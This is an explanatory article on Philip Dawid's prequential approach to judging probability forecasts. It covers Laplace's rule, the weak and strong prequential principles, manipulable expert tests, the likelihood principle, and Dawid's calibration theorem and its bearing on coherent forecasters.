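# Prequential evaluation and prequential learnability: Dawid's framework for judging forecasters one step at a time

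## How does prequential forecasting work?

Prequential evaluation is a way of judging forecasts, and of judging statistical methods by the forecasts they yield. A forecaster predicts the next outcome in a sequence, observes it, and then predicts the one after it with one more observation to draw on. At the end, an assessor compares all the forecasts with the outcomes. The British statistician Philip Dawid set out the approach under this name in 1984. The word joins "predictive" and "sequential", and Dawid includes "probabilistic" as an optional third part in his lecture slides *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*.

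Much of statistics aims to estimate parameters, the unknown constants of a probability distribution that is assumed to have generated the data. Nobody ever observes a parameter, so nobody can check the estimate directly, whereas anyone can check a forecast of tomorrow's rain by waiting a day. Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability* (1999), describe the prequential approach as converting a method of inference into a forecasting system and then looking at how well its forecasts did. A forecasting system is any rule or person that issues a forecast of the next outcome after each history of earlier ones.

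### The protocol

Write the outcomes as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. Dawid's procedure repeats a short cycle:

1. The forecaster looks at the outcomes so far, x₁ to xₙ. At the start there are none.
2. The forecaster issues a forecast for outcome n+1.
3. Outcome n+1 becomes known and joins the history.

A one-step-ahead forecast is a forecast of the next outcome based only on the earlier ones. The assessor can grade the finished list of forecasts on its own or compare it with another forecaster's list for the same outcomes.

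The cycle also works on data that have already been collected. An analyst can reveal the entries one at a time, first putting them in some order if they have none. The forecaster must commit to each forecast before seeing the value, a rule that Dawid's slides label "no peeping".

A forecast can take many forms. A point forecast is a single value, such as 18 degrees for tomorrow's maximum temperature. A probability forecast spreads probability over all possible values. If there are only two, such as rain or no rain, one number is enough. Dawid and Vovk also allow forms in between: an expected value alone, an expected value with a variance (a measure of spread), or an interval that the forecaster backs at odds of at least 99 to 1.

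### Where the idea came from

Weather forecasters had worked this way for decades. Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, traces recognisably modern probability forecasts to a 1920 paper. American forecasters began experimenting with rain probabilities in the mid-1950s, and the US Weather Bureau made them an official nationwide product in 1965. Each forecast gives the probability that at least 0.01 inch of precipitation will fall at a particular measuring point during a stated period, so it can be checked soon afterwards against whether that much fell. By the time Dawid was writing, no other field had evaluated such large sets of probability forecasts in detail, according to *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984).

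In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), an interview with Vovk and Shafer, Dawid recalled twice-yearly meetings where senior physicians and statisticians from University College London discussed how best to use limited resources for medical tests. When the talk once turned to probabilistic predictions, he began to wonder how anyone could test a probability. This led to *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), which used weather forecasting as its running example and started him thinking about the sequential side of the problem. He then read more of the meteorologists' work, including that of Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, and found it more sensible than what statisticians were saying.

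The philosophical motivation came from Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who held that a probability is a person's degree of belief. Dawid attended his lectures at University College. De Finetti insisted that statisticians should make statements about things they can observe, and Dawid concluded that there is little point in making inferences about an unknown mean if nobody will ever learn whether they were right.

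Dawid presented the general approach to the Royal Statistical Society, and his paper *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984) appeared in the 150th-anniversary issue of the society's journal. By his own account, hardly anyone took it up. Shafer remembered colleagues asking how such a scheme could be fundamental when most of statistics treats observations as batches. Dawid replied in the interview that the batch view assumes the order of the data carries no information, which excludes a great deal of the world. The prequential cycle works on sequences with almost any structure.

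### Eight forecasts from Laplace's rule

One of the oldest forecasting systems comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who applied it to whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Each outcome is either 1 or 0. Under Laplace's rule, after r ones in n trials, the probability that the next outcome is 1 is (r+1)/(n+2). Suppose the outcomes turn out to be 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1.

| Trial | Ones so far (r) | Trials so far (n) | Forecast probability of a 1 | Outcome | Probability given to what happened |
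|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3/5 | 1 | 3/5 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 5/7 | 1 | 5/7 |
| 7 | 5 | 6 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 5 | 7 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

The forecast is 1/2 before any data arrive. Two ones raise it to 3/4, the 0 on the third trial lowers it to 3/5, and it then rises until the second 0. The last column records the probability the rule had given to the outcome that occurred, and most ways of scoring the forecasts use these probabilities.

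The table also shows why each forecast should use only earlier outcomes. An analyst who computed the overall share of ones, 6/8, and used it to forecast all eight outcomes would be using each outcome to predict itself. Cross-validation, a common remedy, forecasts each observation from all the others. With Laplace's rule, it would give the first outcome here probability 2/3, because five of the other seven are ones. No outcome enters its own forecast, but the first and fifth outcomes, for example, each help to forecast the other. *Prequential Analysis*, the abstract of a tutorial for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, describes this as an indirect form of the same bias, which one-way forecasting removes. The drawback of one-way forecasting is that the earliest forecasts rest on almost no data.

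### From forecasts to a joint distribution, and back

Laplace's rule gives a forecast after every possible history. Together, these forecasts define a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible sequence of outcomes. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities forecast for each of its outcomes. The sequence 1, 1, 0 has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the sequence 0, 1, 1 also has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. Under this rule, any two sequences of the same length with the same number of ones are equally probable, which is hard to see from the individual forecasts.

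One can also start with a joint distribution and get each forecast by division. The rule's joint distribution gives probability 1/3 to sequences that begin 1, 1 and 1/4 to those that begin 1, 1, 1. After two ones, the probability of a third is therefore 1/4 divided by 1/3, or 3/4, as in the table. Because the conversion works in both directions, Dawid and Vovk treat a forecasting strategy and a joint distribution as equivalent, with one exception. Suppose a forecaster declares a 1 certain on the first trial and a 0 turns up. The joint distribution gives that history probability zero, so the division is by zero and gives no forecast for the second trial, although the forecaster may have one.

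The joint distribution is the forecaster's, and nothing so far requires the outcomes to come from it or from any other distribution. An onlooker also couldn't reconstruct it from the record. Over eight trials with two possible outcomes, the system might have to issue a forecast after any of 255 histories (one before the first trial, two before the second, four before the third, and so on up to 128 before the eighth), and the table shows its forecasts after only eight of them. Under Dawid's prequential principle, the assessment depends only on those eight forecasts and the outcomes that followed.

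This is also why the scheme can include forecasters who follow no formula. A meteorologist may consult a computer forecast, look at the charts and settle on 30 percent, and Dawid pointed out that this need not involve an explicit model. *Probability Forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) illustrates how informal the process could be. It reports a 1972 survey of US National Weather Service forecasters, with 689 completed questionnaires. About half of the respondents were influenced by how they thought the public read the numbers. Some of these forecasters shifted their forecasts towards a flat yes or no, and others towards the long-run frequency of rain.

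In de Finetti's theory, an ideal forecaster whose betting prices never allow an opponent a certain profit still has a joint distribution over everything observable. The prequential set-up does not require one. In Dawid and Vovk's version, the forecasts may be given as they fall due, with no underlying strategy. The history can also include more than past outcomes. Dawid let the weather forecaster use everything known by the day of the forecast.

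### Plug-in and Bayesian systems

Statisticians usually begin with a model, a family of joint distributions, one for each value of a parameter θ. The simplest model for ones and zeros treats the trials as independent, each with the same probability θ of a 1. Since θ is unknown, the model alone does not determine a forecast, and the statistician has to deal with θ before each trial. Dawid describes two main ways to do this.

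A plug-in system estimates θ from the data so far, forecasts as if the estimate were the true value, and updates the estimate after every outcome. The standard choice is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of θ that makes the observed data most probable. In this model it is r/n, the share of ones so far. This estimate works badly at first on the eight outcomes above. Before the first trial r/n is undefined, so the forecaster needs a convention for the first forecast. After one or two ones it equals 1, so the forecaster treats another 1 as certain, but the third outcome is a 0.

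A Bayesian forecasting system never settles on one value of θ. It starts from a prior distribution, which spreads belief over the possible values, and uses each outcome to revise this into a posterior distribution, in which values that made the data more probable carry more weight. The forecast is the average of the forecasts for all the values of θ, weighted by the current posterior πₙ:

P(next outcome | history) = ∫ P_θ(next outcome | history) πₙ(θ) dθ

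Laplace's rule is a system of this kind. It starts from a uniform prior, which gives every θ between 0 and 1 equal weight. A first outcome of 1 multiplies the weight of each θ by θ, and rescaling the weights to total one gives the posterior density 2θ. The average of θ under that density is ∫₀¹ θ · 2θ dθ = 2/3, which is the forecast for trial 2 in the table. After r ones and n−r zeros, the density is proportional to θʳ(1−θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ, and the average of θ is (r+1)/(n+2).

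The two systems' forecasts get closer as data accumulate. After 600 ones in 800 trials, the plug-in forecast is 0.75 and Laplace's is 601/802, or about 0.749. A system can also be both plug-in and Bayesian, because a forecaster who chose (r+1)/(n+2) as an estimate of θ and plugged it in would issue the same forecasts as the Bayesian. There are other types of system too. One of Dawid's examples forecasts each outcome with whichever model in a collection has done best so far.

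### Fair bets and martingales

A probability forecast also works as a price for bets. Wilks reports a test that the meteorologist Edward Epstein proposed in 1966: a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 1/3 should be equally comfortable on either side of a small bet at 2 to 1 against. In Dawid's notation, a bet on an event with probability p returns c(1−p) if the event happens and loses cp if it does not. The bettor chooses c, which is negative for a bet against the event. The average return is p × c(1−p) − (1−p) × cp, which is zero for any c.

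A gambler holds £1 before the third trial above, when the forecast probability of a 1 is 3/4, and chooses c = 40p. A 1 would raise the gambler's capital to £1.10 and a 0 would cut it to 70p. Weighted by their forecast probabilities, 3/4 and 1/4, these amounts average £1. The outcome is a 0, so the gambler has 70p before the fourth trial, when the forecast is 3/5. The gambler now chooses c = 50p, which would gain 20p on a 1 and lose 30p on a 0, so the expected capital after the bet is again unchanged, at 70p. The outcome is a 1, and the capital rises to 90p.

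A sequence like this, whose expected next value given the past always equals its present value, is called a martingale. The gambler's capital remains a martingale even if each stake depends on everything that has already happened. This requires the odds to be right, meaning that the expectation is taken under the same joint distribution that supplies the forecasts. No betting scheme can then raise the gambler's expected capital. If a gambler starts with £1, never risks debt and still grows rich at the forecaster's odds, that is therefore evidence against the forecasts. Many prequential tests use this idea.

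Martingales also help explain why the theory keeps to forecasts of the next outcome. With one-step-ahead forecasts, each bet is settled before the next begins. Someone who bets every day on the weather a week ahead always has several bets open at once, and the outcomes of those bets may be related in ways that depend on the whole joint distribution. Dawid told Vovk and Shafer that with such forecasts, the theoretical results start to depend on assumptions about the underlying process that they otherwise wouldn't need. He agreed that predicting a week ahead is an important problem but said he did not know what to do with it.

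## What does the prequential principle rule out?

The prequential principle limits what an assessor may look at when grading a forecaster. It has a weak and a strong version, and a "super-strong" extension of the strong one. Dawid called it "rather vague" when talking to Vovk and Shafer, and "a meta-principle more than a principle". The definitions he and Vovk had worked out in 1999 are more exact.

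### The weak principle

Under the weak principle, a criterion for judging forecasts should depend only on the forecasts issued, f₁, f₂, …, and the outcomes observed, x₁, x₂, …. Two forecasters with the same record therefore get the same grade, however they arrived at their numbers. Dawid states in his slides that it makes no difference how a system might have behaved on other sequences.

Laplace's rule issues eight forecasts for the outcomes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1. Another forecaster could have written the same eight numbers on a list beforehand and read them out whatever happened. If the first outcome had been 0, Laplace's rule would have given 1/3 for the second trial, while the list would still have given 2/3. The two records are identical on the sequence that occurred, so the weak principle requires identical grades.

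### Marginal probabilities

That may sound too obvious to need a principle, but some natural criteria break it. One of Dawid and Vovk's examples uses marginal probabilities. The marginal probability πᵢ is the probability that a system gives to a 1 on trial i before any data arrive. An assessor might require the outcomes to match these probabilities on average:

(1/n) Σ (xᵢ − πᵢ) → 0

Under Laplace's rule, πᵢ is 1/2 on every trial. On the second trial, for instance, the forecast is 2/3 or 1/3 with equal probability, which averages 1/2. The numbers on the list don't depend on the data, so they are also its marginal probabilities, and they average 0.66. The share of ones was 0.75, so the gap is 0.25 for Laplace's rule and 0.09 for the list, although the two records are the same.

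The criterion can also reject a forecaster who uses the true distribution. Suppose the outcomes follow the joint distribution of Laplace's rule, with θ drawn from its uniform prior. The long-run share of ones is θ, while the marginal probabilities stay at 1/2. Since θ equals 1/2 with probability zero, the criterion almost surely rejects a forecaster who uses this distribution. Replacing πᵢ with the issued forecast pᵢ avoids this problem, by a theorem on calibration that holds for every joint distribution.

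### Significance levels and Example 6

An ordinary significance test also breaks the weak principle. The assessor picks a statistic T with observed value t and reports α = P(T ≥ t), the probability of a result at least that extreme. Although t depends only on the outcomes, α includes the probabilities of sequences that never occurred, and those probabilities depend on forecasts that nobody issued. For example, let T be the number of ones, which was 6. Laplace's rule makes every total from 0 to 8 equally probable, so α is 3/9, or 0.33. For the list, α is 0.46.

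The discrepancy can be much larger. In Dawid and Vovk's Example 6, the outcomes are real numbers and the forecasts are normal distributions, written N(mean, variance). Two models supply the forecasts:

- The autoregressive model starts with N(0, 4/3) and then centres each forecast on half the previous outcome, with variance 1.
- The independent model also starts with N(0, 4/3) but forecasts N(2, 1) from then on, whatever happens.

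Suppose every outcome equals 4. The autoregressive model's forecast mean is half the previous outcome, so it also forecasts N(2, 1) from the second trial on, and the two records are identical.

The assessor now tests each model on the last outcome alone, using the distribution that model gave it before any data arrived. Under the autoregressive model, this distribution is N(0, 4/3), because halving the previous value reduces its variance from 4/3 to 1/3 and the new noise adds 1. The standard deviation is about 1.15, so an outcome of 4 is 3.46 standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of an outcome at least that high is 0.00027. Under the independent model, the distribution is N(2, 1), so an outcome of 4 is 2 standard deviations above the mean, and the corresponding probability is 0.023. An assessor who rejects at the 1 percent level would therefore reject the autoregressive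 model and keep the independent one.

| | Autoregressive model | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the first outcome | N(0, 4/3) | N(0, 4/3) |
| Forecast for each later outcome | N(2, 1) | N(2, 1) |
| Distribution of the last outcome before any data | N(0, 4/3) | N(2, 1) |
| Significance level from the last outcome | 0.00027 | 0.023 |
| Height of the total above its mean after 100 outcomes, in standard deviations | 20.1 | 20.2 |

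The test is wrong because it compares the last outcome with a distribution that the autoregressive model stopped using after the first trial. Both models' forecast for the last outcome was N(2, 1), under which the probability of a value of 4 or more is 0.023.

A test on the sum of the outcomes also gives nearly the same result under both models when the sequence is long. The observed sum is 4n. Under the independent model, the sum has mean 2(n−1) and variance n + 1/3, so the observed sum is 2n + 2 above the mean, or about 2√n standard deviations. Under the autoregressive model, the mean is zero, so the observed sum is 4n above it. But the sum also varies more, because a random shock of one unit carries over as a half, then a quarter and so on, and adds two units in all. The variance is therefore about 4n and the standard deviation about 2√n, so the observed sum is again about 2√n standard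 deviations above the mean. As n grows, both significance levels tend to zero, and so does the difference between them.

A little algebra explains the agreement. Let eᵢ be the forecast error, meaning the outcome minus the mean of the forecast issued for it. Under the independent model, the sum of the outcomes minus its expected value is exactly Σeᵢ. Under the autoregressive model, each forecast mean after the first is half the previous outcome, so

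Σeᵢ = ½Σxᵢ + ½xₙ

The last term hardly matters when n is large, so for either model, a test on the sum of the outcomes is nearly a test on the sum of the forecast errors, which anyone can compute from the record. Dawid and Vovk note that the same holds for stationary autoregressive moving-average models, a broad family of time-series models.

### The strong principle

The weak principle can't be enough on its own, because a criterion that passes every forecaster satisfies it, as does one that fails every forecaster. *Anytime valid and asymptotically optimal inference driven by predictive recursion* (2023) also acknowledges that conforming to the principle does not justify using its own test, which takes the ratio of two systems' forecasts for the observed data.

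The usual justification for a criterion is a probability statement, such as "a correct forecaster would do this badly only one time in a hundred". Such a statement needs a joint distribution, which the record of forecasts and outcomes does not supply. The strong principle therefore requires the statement to hold, at least approximately in a long sequence, whatever joint distribution P generates the outcomes, provided the forecasts are P's own conditional probabilities. The significance level based on the last outcome fails this requirement, but tests based on accumulated forecast errors can meet it. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014), which applies the principles to forecasts of risk, states a looser version that requires the statement to hold only for every P in a specified class.

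A criterion can satisfy the weak principle and still break the strong one. This can happen when an assessor treats the outcomes as independent draws from the issued forecasts. Dawid told Vovk and Shafer that one could think of the outcomes this way and "it wouldn't matter", though he also said that the technical results support the principle only most of the time. An appendix to Dawid and Vovk's paper gives an exception, which Hill found in 1982. Someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly, scoring heads as 1 and tails as 0, and each outcome is the change in score from one toss to the next. A forecaster who sees the tosses gives equal probability to 0 and 1 after tails, and to −1 and 0 after heads. These forecasts are exactly right. Because the changes cancel, their running total stays between −1 and 1. If the outcomes were independent draws from the same list of forecasts, their total would almost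 surely wander further and further from zero. An assessor who expected that wandering would use only the issued forecasts and outcomes, but would almost surely fail a perfect forecaster.

### Collusion and extra information

Dawid and Vovk also restate the strong principle in terms of collusion between nature and the forecaster. Nature sees each forecast and then draws the outcome from it, so if the forecast is a 30 percent chance of rain, it rains with probability 0.3. The forecaster may choose the forecasts by any rule. That rule and nature's draws together determine a joint distribution, and any joint distribution shared by forecaster and nature can arise this way. So instead of requiring a probability statement to hold for every P, one can require it to hold for every strategy the forecaster might adopt, provided that nature colludes.

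This helps explain why the last-outcome test in Example 6 is objectionable. After an outcome of 4, a colluding nature draws the next outcome from N(2, 1) whether the forecaster halves the last outcome or always forecasts a mean of 2. If the forecaster gives only a mean and a variance, nature can collude in many ways, because many distributions share them.

The super-strong principle extends the requirement to cases where both players see the same additional information. A rain forecaster might look at temperature readings, and nature would then draw from the conditional distribution given those readings and the past. Without this extension the theory would hardly apply to real meteorologists. It also covers forecasters who choose their forecasts partly at random, since the random result counts as additional information. *The diachronic Bayesian* (2023) uses the super-strong principle as one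 of its starting points, interpreting it as a requirement that tests based on betting agree with standard probability theory whatever distribution is assumed to generate the data.

### Why ignore forecasts that nobody issued?

One reason to exclude the forecasts that would have been made on other sequences is that the tester usually doesn't know them. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, points out that in many real settings a tester sees only the forecasts made along the sequence that occurred.

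In other cases, the unissued forecasts may not exist. A meteorologist who follows no formula may not know what today's forecast would have been if the past week's weather had been different. Shafer (2023), in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, describes a research team that designs an experiment, sees the result, and only then thinks up the next experiment and the probabilities to test in it. With a different first result, the team might have designed a different second experiment. A joint distribution for the whole project would have to include probabilities for the team's own ideas. Dawid argued that what a forecaster would have done in other circumstances should not matter, and in the interview he called thinking about repeated trials "excess baggage". Shafer found Dawid's argument appealing but reports that other statisticians found it confusing and wondered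 what was being tested.

The prequential principle rules out using a forecaster's assessments for situations that never arose, which sometimes makes the evaluation less precise. *Imprecise probability trees* (2008) considers forecasters whose commitments don't determine a single probability. The upper probability that such a forecaster gives to the observed path generally depends on the excluded assessments. The paper scores the forecaster without them, but gets only an upper bound on that upper probability.

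### Lucky forecasters and strategic ones

Suppose a forecaster matched Laplace's rule on all eight trials but would have declared a 1 certain every day afterwards if the first outcome had been 0. The weak principle gives this forecaster the same grade as Laplace's rule, because the first outcome was a 1 and the absurd forecasts can never come up on this sequence. Those forecasts would matter to someone deciding whether to use the same system in another city, so a good record on one sequence is incomplete evidence for that decision. Luck can also make a good forecaster look bad. *The calibration question* suggests that someone who treats probabilities as personal beliefs may attribute a poor record to bad luck, but must weigh that against the possibility of having known too little.

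Economists have raised a more damaging objection about forecasters who try to fool the test. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) describes a tester, Alice, who wants to know whether Bob is a real expert. Her test uses only the forecasts Bob issues and the outcomes, and it is likely to pass anyone who knows the true distribution, whatever that is. If the test ends after a fixed number of trials, an ignorant Bob can randomize his forecasts so that he is also likely to pass, whatever the outcomes. Shmaya extended this result to infinite sequences, under a mild technical condition on the test.

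As Stewart says, a test that passes every true expert and resists this kind of manipulation must therefore break the weak principle. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) constructed one in *A nonmanipulable test*. Their earlier paper *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (2008) had made clear that such tests must use predictions contingent on data the tester has not observed, so forecasts that were never issued can contain information an assessor needs.

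There are ways round this that keep to the issued forecasts, but each needs something extra:

- Sandroni and Shmaya found a test that works if Alice knows the outcomes are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their probability, and if she also sees an infinite sequence. Neither condition is enough alone. Under both, she can work out Bob's whole joint distribution from the forecasts he issued, so the unissued ones are no longer hidden.
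- Stewart's tester makes forecasts too, starting from a prior. The expert passes by eventually giving the observed outcomes a higher probability than the tester did, as long as their forecasts do not converge too quickly. A true expert can fail, but only if the tester soon learns the right probabilities without help.
- With two experts, one of them informed, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, can identify the informed one from a finite record.

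The objection is therefore strongest when the assessor faces a single strategic forecaster and knows nothing about the source of the data. Even then, the remedy is to demand a full set of contingent forecasts, which a human forecaster could rarely supply.

A researcher deciding how many patients to recruit has to consider results that may never occur. The weak principle does not forbid this, because it applies to the assessment made afterwards. Dawid drew a similar distinction in the interview when discussing the statistician Ronald Fisher, between the production model, which describes how the data came about, and the inferential model, which is suited to analysing them. In one of Fisher's examples, researchers collected data for a table of counts until a stopping rule was met, but Fisher analysed the table as if they had fixed the sample size in advance.

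### The likelihood principle

Stopping rules are also a classic subject of dispute over the likelihood principle, which is older than the prequential principle. The likelihood function is the probability of the data, viewed as a function of the unknown parameter. *Bayesian Confirmation Theory and the Likelihood Principle* interprets the principle to mean that two sets of data provide the same evidence if their likelihood functions are proportional. Dawid first encountered Allan Birnbaum's proof of the principle at a seminar during his diploma year at Cambridge, and it helped draw him into the foundations of statistics.

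The first seven outcomes above contain five ones and two zeros, and the second zero comes last. One researcher might have planned to run seven trials, and another to stop at the second zero. The likelihood functions for the two plans are 21θ⁵(1−θ)² and 6θ⁵(1−θ)², which are proportional, so under the likelihood principle the two results are the same evidence. But an ordinary test of θ = 1/2 against larger values gives a significance level of 0.23 for the first plan and 0.11 for the second.

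On this point the weak prequential principle agrees with the likelihood principle. A forecaster who said 1/2 every time would have had the same record in both studies. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) states that under both principles inferences depend only on the observed data. The blog post *evidential equivalence and truth* (2012) questions whether statistical methods must respect this kind of equivalence, though its author had been planning a dissertation defending the likelihood principle.

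The two principles also differ in that the likelihood principle concerns when two sets of data are equivalent, given a model, while the weak prequential principle concerns when two forecasters are equivalent and needs no model. The sequences 1, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 1 have the same likelihood function, θ²(1−θ), so they provide the same evidence about θ. But the forecasts from Laplace's rule average 0.64 on the first sequence and 0.44 on the second, although the share of ones is 0.67 in both. An assessor checking average forecasts against frequencies would rate the rule higher on the first sequence, and the weak principle allows that. It also allows an assessor to use parts of a forecast that the likelihood leaves out, such as its mean and variance.

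A forecaster can do well by prequential standards without following the likelihood principle. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) points out that a method can be well calibrated even if it depends on the data through more than the likelihood and its forecasts don't fit into one coherent joint distribution. In *Fisherian Inference in Likelihood and Prequential Frames of Reference* (1991), Dawid compared the likelihood and prequential principles and argued that inferential models that respect either one will typically also be justified by ordinary sampling theory when there are enough data.

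## When are forecasts calibrated, and must calibrated forecasters agree?

The weak prequential principle allows an assessor to compare average forecasts with frequencies. Forecasts are calibrated if the two agree over a long run. How demanding this is depends on which trials go into the averages:

- Overall calibration uses every trial. If a forecaster's rain probabilities average 40 percent, it should rain on about 40 percent of days.
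- Calibration at a given value uses only the trials whose forecast was at or near that value. It should rain on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast.
- Calibration on a selection uses any trials the assessor picks, such as every second day, or Tuesdays that follow two wet days. The selection must be admissible, which means that the assessor decides whether to include a trial before its outcome is known.

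In the eight trials from the first section, Laplace's rule gave a probability of 2/3 three times, and the outcome was a 1 each time. The frequency at that value was therefore 100 percent, but three trials are far too few to judge calibration. Calibration in this sense is a property of long sequences, and the theorems about it concern infinite ones.

### Alternating rain

Suppose it rains on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day. One forecaster gives a 100 percent chance of rain on odd days and 0 percent on even days, while another gives 50 percent every day. Both are calibrated overall and at each value they use, since it rains on all of the 100 percent days, none of the 0 percent days and half of the 50 percent days. But only the first forecaster's predictions help people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

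*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) uses this example to compare calibration with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome. The paper groups days with the same forecast and writes the Brier score as the sum of two parts. The calibration score is the average squared gap between a group's forecast and its frequency of rain. The refinement score measures how much the weather varies within the groups.

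| Forecasts on odd and even days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The forecaster in the last row is badly calibrated, since it always rains on the days given a 75 percent chance and never on the days given 25 percent. But the forecaster has recognised the pattern, and has a quarter of the Brier score of the calibrated forecaster who always gives 50 percent. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

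Another remedy keeps calibration as the criterion but checks it on more selections of days. In Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014), which uses the same example, the assessor checks only the odd days. It rains on all of them, so the constant 50 percent forecast fails, while the perfect forecasts still pass. Selecting every second day is enough here because the weather depends only on the date. If the weather depends on earlier outcomes, the selection has to take those into account too.

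### Dawid's calibration theorem

Requiring calibration on such selections is reasonable only if a forecaster who knows the true distribution can achieve it. Dawid proved in 1982 that such a forecaster is almost surely calibrated on any given admissible selection.

As before, xᵢ is the outcome of trial i and pᵢ the forecast probability of a 1. Let sᵢ be 1 if the assessor includes trial i and 0 otherwise, and let nₖ be the number of trials included among the first k. Take any joint distribution for the outcomes and anything else the forecaster observes, and let the forecasts be its own conditional probabilities. Then, with probability one under that distribution, if the number of included trials grows without limit,

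(1/nₖ) Σ sᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ) → 0

where the sum runs over the first k trials. The expression on the left is the frequency of ones in the selection minus the average forecast there.

The proof works with a weighted version of the errors:

1. Divide the forecast error on the first selected trial by 1, the error on the second by 2, the error on the third by 3, and so on. Let Uₖ be the running total of these weighted errors after k trials.
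2. Before each outcome, the forecast, the decision to include the trial and the weight are already fixed. The expected outcome is the forecast itself, so the expected weighted error is zero. Uₖ is therefore a martingale, like the capital of a gambler in fair games.
3. An outcome that is either 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the j-th selected trial adds at most 1/(4j²) to the variance of the total. Martingale increments are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, where π is the usual 3.14159…, and the variance of Uₖ can never exceed π²/24, or about 0.41.
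4. By a standard theorem, a martingale whose variance stays bounded settles down to a finite limit with probability one.
5. Kronecker's lemma completes the proof. It is a result about ordinary sequences of numbers: if the weighted total converges, the plain average of the errors must tend to zero.

To see why the last step should hold, suppose the errors averaged 0.1 forever. The weighted total would then grow roughly like 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which has no limit, contradicting step 4.

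Step 2 requires that the selection rule not see the outcome. An assessor who saw the outcomes first could include only the dry days. The frequency of rain in the selection would then be zero whatever the forecasts were, and the expected error on an included trial would no longer be zero. The rule may use anything known beforehand, including the forecast. An assessor can therefore select the days with a forecast within a percentage point of 30 percent, so the theorem also covers calibration at a given value.

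The proof does not require independent or identical trials. The outcomes need not be zeros and ones, as long as their variances stay below some fixed bound. The event may also change from day to day. For example, a forecaster might name a temperature range each evening with a 75 percent chance of containing the next day's maximum, and in the long run 75 percent of these ranges should contain it. Dawid also showed that the gap between frequency and average forecast shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of the number of selected trials. Since the theorem holds for every joint distribution, calibration on an admissible selection satisfies the strong prequential principle as well as the weak one.

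### Laplace's rule on dependent outcomes

The model behind Laplace's rule treats the trials as independent. Suppose an analyst applies the rule to a Markov chain, a sequence in which each outcome depends on the one before. The next outcome is a 1 with probability 0.9 after a 1, and with probability 0.3 after a 0. In the long run, three quarters of the outcomes are ones, so the rule's forecast approaches 0.75.

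The rule passes both of the simpler checks. Its average forecast and the overall frequency both tend to 0.75. This is also the only value it keeps forecasting indefinitely, so checking calibration at a given value adds nothing. Dawid remarked that these checks are a poor test of the model, because the rule passes them whenever the share of ones converges, which happens for all but pathological sources of data.

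The assessor now selects only the trials that follow a 1, which is admissible because the previous outcome is known. The forecasts on these trials still tend to 0.75, but the frequency of ones is 0.9. The frequency is 0.3 on the trials that follow a 0. Laplace's rule is miscalibrated on both selections, and the two errors cancel in the overall average. The theorem still holds, because these outcomes do not come from the joint distribution that the rule defines. If they came from independent trials with any constant probability, the frequency after a 1 would match the overall frequency.

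Failure on an admissible selection is therefore evidence against the whole model, and the selection often indicates what is wrong with it, which here was that it ignored the previous outcome.

### A forecaster with no room for doubt

The theorem also applies to the forecaster's own joint distribution, even if that distribution doesn't match the actual weather. De Finetti's ideal forecaster, whom Bayesians call "coherent", sets betting prices that never guarantee a loss. All of a coherent forecaster's probabilities come from one joint distribution, so the forecaster must assign probability one to being calibrated on any admissible selection.

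Dawid illustrated this problem with a forecaster who each day states a median for tomorrow's maximum temperature, a value that the temperature is as likely to exceed as not. Suppose the temperature exceeds the median on 80 of the first 100 days. Under the forecaster's own distribution, these are 100 independent events with probability 1/2, and the chance of 80 or more is below one in a billion. An onlooker would conclude that the forecaster sets the medians too low. But the forecaster must still give probability 1/2 to the temperature exceeding the next median, because a coherent forecaster has already allowed for the past record in choosing it.

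The problem arises because the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Someone who answers a quiz all at once, giving medians for quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury, gets no such feedback. If 80 percent of the true values exceed the medians, this person could coherently have suspected beforehand that they tend to guess low, which would make their errors related rather than independent. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews the theorems for both cases. An assessor who learns every earlier outcome before the next assessment always expects to be calibrated. When the order of the events is irrelevant, an assessor without this feedback expects to be calibrated only if they regard the events as independent.

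A coherent forecaster can't recalibrate their own forecasts in light of their past record. Suppose it has rained on only 20 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast. A sensible reader would take the next 30 percent to mean 20 percent. But the forecaster already had that record when working out the 30 percent, so changing it to 20 percent would give two probabilities for the same event on the same information.

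Dawid found this hard to reconcile with what Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, under which no possible event should receive probability zero. The rule needs exceptions, because a dart has to land somewhere and every exact point on the board has probability zero. Dawid was willing to exempt events like that, which nobody needs to take seriously. But miscalibration is common in practice, and no realistic forecaster would rule it out. Dawid wrote that this shook his confidence in coherence as a universal standard.

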